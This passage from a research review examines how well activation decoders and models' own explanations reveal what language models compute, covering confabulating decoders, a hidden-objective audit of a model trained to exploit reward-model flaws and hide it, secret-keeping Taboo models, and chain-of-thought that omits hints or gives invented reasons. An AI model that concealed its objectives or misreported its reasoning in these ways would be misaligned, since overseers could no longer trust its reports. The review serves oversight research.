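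*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) appears to find the opposite. In a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% of specific claims affected the reconstruction, and Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of a description. Both results can be right if the details are redundant. If a description contains five names that all suggest an American technology company, changing all five will affect the reconstruction, but changing only one will hardly affect it. Redundancy would also help explain why training removes so few false details.

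### Competition mathematics

People want to use decoders to learn how a model reached its answer, which is very different from learning what names and quotations a text contains. To test decoders on this, researchers gave about 900 school competition problems to three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B). The models had to answer immediately, without writing any steps, so any reasoning had to take place in their activations. An NLA then described each model's activation just before the answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the descriptions.

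The Qwen descriptions were nearly useless. The table gives the other two models' results on the 123 easiest problems. Each model solved 45 of them.

| Share of descriptions that... | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mention the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| single it out from other numbers | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
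| contain at least a hint of relevant reasoning | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| show a coherent line of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The descriptions contain many numbers, so a description can mention the correct answer without singling it out. When asked how many 24-cent cans of soup a person can buy for a dollar, Gemma correctly answered 4. The description mentioned penny prices and 25-cent candies, and gave both 4 and 41 as possible answers. The best descriptions were much clearer. For the slope of a line through two points, one gave the correct formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2.

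A decoder that guessed the problem and the answer would produce much the same pattern as the one in the table, because a sensible route to a correct answer is easier to invent than one to an incorrect answer. To test how far guessing could go, the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten examples of real descriptions and a problem, but no activation, and asked it to make up a description. They then passed the invented descriptions to the reconstructor. A single invented description usually led to a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten did as well as the real one.

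This control resembles Nisbett and Wilson's comparison between people and outside observers. It somewhat favors Sonnet, which had ten attempts while the verbalizer had one. The gap for single attempts suggests that the real descriptions contain information from the activation, but it is small enough that a good reconstruction can't show that the reasoning in a description is real.

The researchers also changed the price of the soup so that the answer changed, and compared the activations. All three NLAs reconstructed these activations less accurately than always guessing the average activation would. Their errors were therefore larger than the differences between versions of the problem, though Gemma's descriptions did respond to those differences.

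In the most tempting example, Gemma had to find the smallest $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are rare composite numbers that pass a common test for primes. The smallest of them is 561, so the description seems to explain the mistake. When the researchers edited Carmichael numbers out of the description and used the edit to steer Gemma, it gave the right answer.

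However, Claude Opus could guess the same mistake without seeing the description. When Gemma had to make up a description from the problem and the wrong answer, it mentioned Carmichael numbers in 3 of 10 attempts. Steering with vectors from other problems also corrected the answer 17% of the time. The description may still be right, but all of this evidence could be explained even if it were wrong. Across all 763 wrong answers, only one other description gave a similarly convincing reason for the error.

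The problem may not lie entirely with the NLAs. Models of this size may do little reasoning before they answer, and may not have computed an answer by the layer the NLA describes. In that case there would be nothing for the NLA to describe.

### Vague and invented answers from activation oracles

Activation oracles answer questions, so they can also fail by giving answers too general to be wrong. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles for Qwen3 models often did this, and that they confidently hallucinated when pushed to be more specific. In one set of 77 answers about reasoning problems, a Claude judge classed 49% as vague or generic. A typical answer about a logic puzzle would be that the model was working through cases, without specifying which ones.

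The invented answers, like those of NLAs, tend to be wrong but close to the real content. While the target was counting ways to arrange plates in a circle, an oracle described arranging the letters of "BANANA", a common textbook exercise on the same topic. In the mathematics test, an oracle given activations from a problem about eight tentacles in four pairs of handcuffs described pairing eight people into four couples, and gave the correct formula and answer, 105. For a bucket that loses two gallons of water every ten minutes, it described filling a container at two litres every ten minutes.

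On arithmetic, the oracles' answers hardly depended on the problem. Researchers asked one to predict the target's answer before the target had written anything, and "10" and "12" came up for every problem, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. Chalnev's decoder had a similar set of default numbers. The researchers didn't rule out that an oracle ranks the right number just below its default, but a user who sees only the written answer couldn't tell.

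A decoder can make up an answer using material from the question itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and asked one about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks. The oracle gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names, stating that users choose "C4YOURSELF" to be "sticky" in people's minds.

Scores also shifted by about 10 points when the researchers reworded the question. One version asked, "Why did the assistant answer with this?" Another asked whether the assistant had answered that way out of ethical concern, which suggests a reason that the oracle can simply accept. Many of the improvements reported from new training methods are smaller than 10 points. The researchers think their simple training on one narrow dataset probably made both problems worse.

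Some apparent failures come from the scoring. *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that oracles for Qwen models often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the activation. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But when a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic case were picked at random, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic case 83% of the time, so it had used information from the activations that its written answers did not show.

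### Training for fewer false claims

*Building Better Activation Oracles* also introduced AObench, a set of tests for oracles that covers hallucination, vagueness, hidden words and numbers, and several other areas. Results are adjusted so that guessing scores 0. An oracle trained by the original method scored 0.244, and the improved version scored 0.435. Better conversational data was the largest single improvement, raising the score to 0.310 by itself. The rest of the gain came from supplying activations from five layers instead of one, training on text that the target had written, and inserting the activations more strongly.

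The score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. This score averages four different tests, including naming the subject of a problem and predicting a number, so it isn't the percentage of the oracle's claims that are true. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large relative improvement, but it is still low. The researchers say their oracles still hallucinate frequently, though less when they receive activations from more tokens.

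For NLAs, the simplest remedy is to reward claims that match the text. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* added a bonus for the share of names and numbers in a description that also appear in the original text. Over 800 steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417 while the FVE stayed at about 0.42, so false names aren't necessary for reconstruction, even if they help. But the method checks only for exact matches, so a verbalizer could earn the bonus by mentioning fewer names or copying words from the text, neither of which would make it better at describing the target's thinking.

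Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Their starting point is that the standard reward can ignore true and useful statements. Suppose a description narrows down the possible activations to a set with average $\mu$. If all activations have length 1, the smallest average squared error the reconstructor can achieve is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert$$

If four equally likely activations point east, west, north and south, their average is zero and the error is 2. The correct description "east or west" rules out half of them, but the remaining two also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for the information.

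In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between east and north, the description "east or west" is enough to identify east as the original. The verbalizer's reward increases with how much its description helps, averaged over many levels of noise. The resulting descriptions were about as informative as those from standard training, and a smaller share of their claims were false or unsupported: 72% instead of 84% for Qwen, 61% instead of 78% for Gemma, and 73% instead of 81% for Apertus. Most claims were still false or unsupported, however. Like the standard reward, the new one doesn't compare descriptions with the text, so it can still favour unsupported wording, as Lek and colleagues acknowledge.

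Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tried to identify unreliable answers instead of preventing them. They found that asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal for any oracle they tested. Agreement among twenty sampled answers was much more informative. When the user could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one directly worked even better.

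*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports how agreement between samples affects accuracy in the game of Taboo, where the oracle has to name a secret word. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but four out of five cases were left without an answer. The same filter would catch few errors from the oracle that answered "10" and "12" to every arithmetic problem.

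## Whether a decoder reports the target's knowledge or its own

Even a correct statement from a decoder may reveal little about the target. Suppose the target has processed the words "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and a decoder given the activations outputs the statement that the official currency is the New Zealand dollar. The target's activations may have represented the dollar, but the decoder is also a language model that has learned the world's currencies. It could have recovered only the words "New Zealand" from the activations and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. The answer is privileged information only if the decoder got the dollar from the target's activations.

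Li and colleagues asked a decoder this question in several wordings. It sometimes answered correctly and sometimes gave the currency as "the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", which looks like a phrase copied from the text. When they stated in the question that the currency must be the shekel, the decoder answered that it was "indeed the Shekel". An answer can therefore come from the target's state, the recovered text, the decoder's own knowledge or the question itself.

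### Answering from the text alone

A Llama model that received only the input text and the questions did as well on average as a trained decoder. Like Nisbett and Wilson's outside observers, it had no access to the internal state being reported on, so the test can't show that the target's internal state contributed to the decoder's answers.

But a decoder never receives the text, so Li and colleagues also had to check whether it could recover enough of the text. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 8.8 million passages to reproduce texts from the target's activations. Given the activations for every token, the copy reproduced unfamiliar sentences almost word for word. Given only one activation, inversion models kept the structure but often got the details wrong. One changed a release date of May 2, 2003 to September 23, 2003, and Pizza Hut Park to the Emirates Stadium. When NLAs get names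 and dates wrong, the errors are often similar.

Li and colleagues then gave the recovered texts to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the same questions. The table compares its answers with those of a decoder trained on *LatentQA* data and those of a model that received the original text. All three models and the target were versions of Llama. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

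| Question | Decoder, from activations | Model given the original text | Model given the recovered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| A food's country of origin | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| An athlete's position | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| An athlete's sport | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| The company behind a product | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| A star's constellation | 41% | 43% | 42% |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 64% |

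The untrained Patchscopes method averaged 38%, or 49% when Li and colleagues ran the same code in a different order.

These results show that this test, which earlier studies had used as evidence for decoders, can't distinguish a decoder that reports the target's knowledge from one that reports its own. The decoder may still have used the target's knowledge. It did better on the two questions about athletes, which could be a sign of privileged information, but it had also been trained to answer briefly, which helps when only the first 20 tokens count.

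Activation oracles have the same problem. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* points out that, besides recovering the text, an oracle can sometimes answer from its own general knowledge.

### PersonaQA: facts about invented people

A better test needs facts that the target has learned and the decoder hasn't. Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each of them a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They trained target models on 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person. Each target then processed only the words "My name is" followed by a name, and the decoder answered questions about that person. Recovering the text was no longer enough to answer them, because it contained only the person's name.

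A name can still suggest an answer, so this dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. The scores below are averages over the six attributes.

| Version | Example | Model given only the text | Patchscopes | *LatentQA* decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantastical | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes zephyrball | 0% | 0% | 0% |

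The decoder did best when a stereotype gave the right answer. It named the correct country for 72% of the stereotyped people, but for only 3% after the shuffle. Patchscopes' higher average on the shuffled facts came mainly from what appear to be lucky guesses about sports and board games. As a check, Li and colleagues asked a Llama model for the same number of answers without giving it any activations. It scored 19% on both, not far below Patchscopes.

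When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the decoder wrongly gave the person's original, stereotyped country 94% of the time, evidently answering from the name. This is confabulation as defined earlier, because the decoder mostly gave the same country whether or not the target had learned a different one.

The fantastical version removes all stereotypes and prevents the decoder from guessing a common answer such as football. The zeros aren't due to the target failing to learn. When Li and colleagues questioned the target directly, it scored 50% to 92%, depending on the attribute, while an untrained model scored zero.

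This version may be too hard, though, because a decoder would have to write "zephyrball", a word it had never encountered, to answer correctly. Li and colleagues then taught a decoder about 160 fantastical people and tested it on 40 others whom only the target had learned. Its average rose to 24%. Some of this must be guessing, because each attribute now had at most ten possible answers. A simple probe, which has no general knowledge, averaged 25% from the same target's activations.

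The probe's low score suggests that when the target is given only a name, its activations may contain little of what it has learned. If so, even a perfect decoder would do poorly on PersonaQA. Failing to find the answer would then not be a defect in the decoder, but it should still not confidently give a stereotyped one.

### A decoder that knows more than its target

In Li and colleagues' reverse test, only the decoder had learned about the fantastical people, and the target was an ordinary Llama model. The target contained no information about these people, so a faithful decoder would have scored zero. The *LatentQA* decoder scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%.

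Such an error would be serious in an audit. If a decoder has learned about a dangerous procedure and the target hasn't, the decoder could describe it, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the target knew the procedure.

One way to try to separate the decoder's knowledge from the target's is to use a different model as the decoder. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral model to decode Llama's activations, it scored only 0% to 20% on the six kinds of question in the first table. Asked about a text on paella, it gave Japan as the dish's origin. Li and colleagues accept that their training may have been inadequate, but *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also found that a model generally explains its own computations better than a different model does. A copy of the target therefore seems to make the best decoder, even though its knowledge is the hardest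 to distinguish from the target's.

The main models in these experiments had about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and most of the tests used short factual questions. Li and colleagues report similar results on other kinds of task, but they leave open whether larger decoders would be more faithful. They tested Patchscopes and *LatentQA* decoders, which came before the more broadly trained activation oracles and NLAs. For future tests, they suggest inputs on which the target and the decoder would give different answers. If the target's activations change the decoder's answer, that would be evidence that the decoder is using them.

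### Secrets that are not in the text

Karvonen and colleagues addressed this criticism by testing oracles on their own version of the shuffled PersonaQA. They chose it because its words are familiar to the oracle but its facts don't follow from the names. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained models, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Many answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so giving one of those answers every time would score 3% to 5%. The oracles therefore seem to have found some of what the targets had learned, though most of their answers were wrong.

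Karvonen and colleagues found that the targets correctly answered over 80% of open questions, such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" On yes-or-no questions, such as whether her favourite sport was hockey, the targets were right only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The oracles for the Llama and Qwen models did better on the yes-or-no questions than the targets did. This advantage can't easily come from the text, which contained only a name, or from the oracles' general knowledge, which the shuffle had made useless.

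The game of Taboo provides a similar test. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each with a different secret word. In one prompt, a user demanded to know the word but gave no hints. Although the oracle had been trained only on the original Gemma, it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

They also tested a Llama model that follows a hidden instruction and keeps it secret. The oracle did only slightly better than the earlier methods on this test, scoring 59% against 52%. This result is weaker evidence of privileged information because the prompt contains the instruction in coded form, so an oracle might recover the coded text and decipher it itself.

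An oracle biased toward saying "moon" will sometimes name a Taboo model's hidden word by chance. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that largely rules this out. The test applies existing NLAs, without retraining, to Taboo versions of the models they were trained on. Three versions of the same model, each hiding a different word, process the same user message, and the descriptions point to three different words. The text and the verbalizer are the same in each case, so the difference must come from the target's activations.

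Another way to reduce the influence of the text is to subtract it. Karvonen and colleagues gave an original model and a fine-tuned copy the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then gave the oracle only the difference between their activations. What the models shared, including most of their representation of the request, largely cancelled out. An auditing agent that used the oracle's answers could typically identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. It did about as well as an agent with an earlier interpretability method and slightly better than one that could only talk to the models.

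A secret that is absent from the text still doesn't count as privileged information if prompting can reveal it. In the secret-keeping tests, one of the best prompting methods was to have the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is". The oracles outperformed the best prompting methods on two of three tasks.

Bazzani and Mossing made a similar comparison for NLAs, asking, for example, for the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. They gave Qwen3-8B either the essay or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from it. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of 32 wordings of the question, so the descriptions contained information that Qwen didn't provide when asked about the text. But the clues to the writer's language were in the essay, and the verbalizer may have learned to interpret such clues better than Qwen does. The comparison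 therefore can't show whether the target or the verbalizer identified the language.

The Taboo and PersonaQA results show that decoders can do more than recover text and add their own knowledge. They don't show how often a decoder draws on the target's state in ordinary use. Each target had been specially trained to have a secret or a set of facts, and in most of the tests the prompt mentioned the secret or the person. When Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues took activations from prompts unrelated to the Taboo game, none of their oracles could recover any of the secret words.

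### The hidden-objective audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs in a more realistic investigation. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. It learned about the flaws from fictional documents describing an Oxford study that listed 52 of them, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal that it did so.

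The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to discover that the target knew it was exploiting documented flaws, not just list some odd habits. By using an NLA and talking to the target, the agent could succeed without searching the target's training data. In a typical successful run, it got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and found NLA descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models, some of which mentioned the Oxford study.

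Neither the conversation nor the texts used to train the NLA mentioned the study. But both halves of the NLA started as copies of the audited model, so their parameters already contained what that model had learned from the fictional documents. The NLA could have been reporting its own knowledge, as Li and colleagues' decoder did when it described fantastical people the target had never learned about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the NLA began with this implicit knowledge, and interpret the result as training having brought that knowledge out.

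Two details suggest that the activations also mattered. The descriptions mentioned reward-model flaws most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, where earlier research had also found signs of them. Descriptions from NLAs for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. If the verbalizer were only repeating what was in its parameters, the token and the layer should make less difference. The evidence is not conclusive, because the NLAs for the two layers came from separate training runs. A direct control would be to give the same NLA activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and check whether its descriptions still mention the study.

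For some purposes, an auditor may not need to know which model the information came from. If the NLA started as a copy of the target, its initial knowledge was also the target's, so it can still reveal what the target has learned. But the auditor may also want to know whether the target was using this knowledge when it added the chocolate. The NLA's description can show this only if it depends on the target's activations at the time.

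### Oracles that stop reporting a concept

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles trained on a model with a secret were poor at identifying that secret. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), then trained oracles on the copies' activations. The table shows how well the oracles identified the word when the target gave hints freely and had been trained only on the game.

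| The oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

All the oracles were worse at identifying the word when the target had learned to refuse such questions, and they differed less from one another. Bersia and Gaintseva also created targets with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". Oracles trained on a model hiding "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", while the "moon" oracles showed the reverse pattern. The blind spot therefore depends on the oracle's training and isn't a general inability to read a particular target.

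The oracle's own activations still contained information about the secret word, since a probe could identify the word from them far more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the changes that training had made to the oracle's layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word partly recovered. But the oracles often confidently gave a different word, so a user would get no warning that the answer was wrong.

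Fornasiere and colleagues found similar blind spots for unwanted behaviours. They used small OLMo models that had learned either to promote Italian food or to bring up military submarines. An oracle trained on an Italian-food model usually missed the same preference in other models, even those that had acquired it by a different training method, but it detected the fixation on submarines about as well as an oracle trained on a normal model. An oracle trained on a submarine model tended to miss the fixation on submarines but not the preference for Italian food.

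They offer a tentative explanation. The target's activation for a prompt $x$ can be roughly divided into three parts:

$$h(x) = \mu + q(x) + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average activation, $q(x)$ represents Italian food, and $\delta(x)$ represents the content of the prompt. The correct answers in training depend on the prompt, so the oracle learns to use $\delta(x)$. Every training example also contains $q(x)$, but no correct answer refers to it. Training would penalise the oracle for mentioning Italian food, so the oracle learns to ignore $q(x)$. An oracle trained on a normal model does not learn to ignore $q(x)$, because its training examples do not contain it.

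This might also explain why the NLA in the hidden-objective audit had no such blind spot, although it started as a copy of the audited model. Its reward came from reconstructing activations, so mentioning anything that varied between them, including how strongly they represented reward-model flaws, could raise that reward. An oracle has no such incentive if its training questions never cover the behaviour. No one has tested this explanation by training an oracle and an NLA on the same model with the same secret.

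Both studies used extreme cases, where the model had fully acquired the secret or behaviour before the oracle's training began. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only five words and one family of models, and the OLMo models had only about 1 billion parameters. The blind spot could be weaker if a behaviour developed gradually or appeared in only a few training examples.

Still, the findings limit what the earlier Taboo results can show about real audits. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on the original Gemma and then applied it to copies with secrets. The oracle's unfamiliarity with those copies may have helped it, though they regarded it as a handicap. An auditor can do the same only if there is an earlier version of the model without the behaviour, and there may be none if the behaviour emerged during pretraining. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers also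 report how well an oracle works when it has trained on the model under investigation.

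## Models explaining their own answers and behaviour

A model explaining its own answer can draw on far more of its activations than a decoder receives. But in the clearest recorded case, the model described a different method from the one researchers found inside it.

### The addition case

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. They trained a replacement model that imitates Claude's computation with 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognisable thing. They traced which features influenced which others between the input and the answer. To learn each feature's role in addition, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

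Claude added the numbers along two paths at once. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95.

The researchers then had Claude answer the same question in a conversation and asked how it got the result. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. When the researchers traced the sum again in this longer conversation, they found the same features, so the new wording hadn't made Claude switch to the carrying method taught in school.

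The tracing uses a replacement model, so it only suggests how Claude itself works. The researchers tested such hypotheses by changing features in Claude. In one test, Claude had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which also involves adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When they replaced the feature for that addition with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the last-digit path does affect Claude's output.

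Claude's explanation counts as confabulation because Claude gave it as an account of what it had done, but its content came from how people usually explain addition. The explanation was roughly right that Claude combined the 6 and the 9, but the carrying and the separate addition of the tens do not appear in the traced paths. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a different process. Nothing in training required Claude's explanations to match how it adds.

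The tracing could have missed a carrying step, because it captures only a fraction of Claude's computation and gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The researchers also didn't change how Claude adds to see whether its explanation would change. Claude may also have treated the question as a request to justify the answer, like Swati in the stocking shop.

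### Reasoning written before an answer

Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. Models also often write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model processes this text when it produces the answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that it may not. The researchers tested this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and checking what the model would answer. If further sentences no longer change the answer, it was probably already fixed by that point.

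Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives examples of both kinds. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal features for finding the square root of 64, which matched its written steps. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no evidence of one. If they also suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to it.

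Tracing takes hours even for a short prompt, so most studies use a simpler test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A with the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such hints could change models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

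Newer results vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. The figures also depend on the scoring method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

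Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. The figures don't establish this, because a keyword can appear when a model is only checking its answer against the hint, and a final answer may leave out most of the reasoning. But they mean that someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

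Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar problems with ordinary questions. Models often seemed to have a bias linked to the question's form and to write reasoning that justified the biased answer. Some of the pattern could come from models recalling different facts on different occasions, but the researchers present several lines of evidence that this isn't the full explanation.

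Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful in what it does include. In their hint tests on three small models, the reasoning failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. When they replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. The reasoning therefore sometimes helped produce the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

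Their objection fits the distinction between omission and confabulation. A model that leaves out the professor's opinion has omitted a cause, but it confabulates only if it gives as the deciding reason something that played no part in its answer. Hint tests mostly count omissions, so their results don't measure how often models confabulate.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning many times. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that much of the reasoning is incomplete and not unfaithful. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its attempts would do about as well:

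$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

Such a model would still leave the hint out about seven times in eight. For hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

### Explanations given after an answer

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. At the start of the model's reasoning, they inserted a decision to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. Some versions gave an extreme reason, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Others gave a plausible one, that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. They later asked the model to explain its answer.

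With the insertion, the share of lists that included the obvious choice fell from more than 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason. The researchers then asked the model why it had left the item out and counted how often it gave the inserted reason as its own.

| Model | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
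| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

The models usually invented other reasons. Some said they had preferred scientists who worked mainly in the twentieth century, which would hardly exclude Einstein.

Some of these rates may be too low because the researchers appear to have asked the question after all 30,000 answers with an insertion, including those that still contained the item. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 44% of its answers after a plausible reason, so it had no omission to explain in those cases. If it disclosed nothing in them, its disclosure rate for real omissions would be about 63%. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%.

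Many of the false explanations may be lies rather than confabulations. At least one model admitted that its "private" reasoning contained an instruction to avoid Einstein, so it could still refer to the inserted text. All three models were also much less willing to disclose the reason when it was hatred of humans, even though that reason changed their answers about as often as the plausible one, or more often. Hao and colleagues found that directions linked to deception and sycophancy were strongly active during the false explanations. These findings suggest concealment, whereas Claude had no obvious motive to hide how it adds.

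Explanations can still be useful on average. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps others predict its behaviour. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Another model then predicts the first model's judgement of a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

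$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is one third. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' average scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger.

This is good evidence that the explanations contain information specific to the model, but it doesn't show that the model inspected its decision. A model that has learned to associate age with heart disease may use age in its diagnosis and separately mention age when it explains the diagnosis. The explanation would then help a predictor because the same learned association produced both the diagnosis and the explanation.

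Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models gave the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. It chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that models can give different answers and explanations for the same input on different runs. Mayne and colleagues took one answer per input, so some of the misleading cases may be due to chance.

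### Predicting one's own behaviour

Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations with the guesses of outside observers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with models, but gave the observer much more information. They fine-tuned a model on about 30,000 questions about how it would respond to various prompts, then trained a second model to answer the same kind of questions about the first. If the first model used only what was in this training data, it should not have consistently predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did.

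A typical question gave the beginning of a sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asked for the second character of the model's continuation. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the correct answer was "u". The models had to answer without writing any reasoning, and the researchers tested them on sets of prompts not used in training.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so differences in general ability can't explain the result. Even with more data, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy on itself.

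In a second experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o model that they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude's answers, which also changed its responses to other prompts. They gave it no new training in predicting itself, but its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Memorised facts about its old behaviour can't explain why its predictions matched the new behaviour more often.

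Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. It may begin to compute its answer to the prompt, then read off the second character without writing the answer. Such a prediction is grounded, but it requires no knowledge of why the model would give that answer. Simulation would also explain why models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. A model probably can't compute a whole story before it writes the first word.

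The advantage also disappeared when the models had to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer, a task much closer to explaining one's own behaviour. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

### Knowledge of language

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no advantage at all. They tested 21 open models without any extra training. For a pair of sentences that differed slightly, one grammatical and one not, they first measured how much more probable the model made one than the other:

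$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They then asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. This gave a second number, $\Delta_{\text{asked}}$. If model $A$ can report its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of another model $B$:

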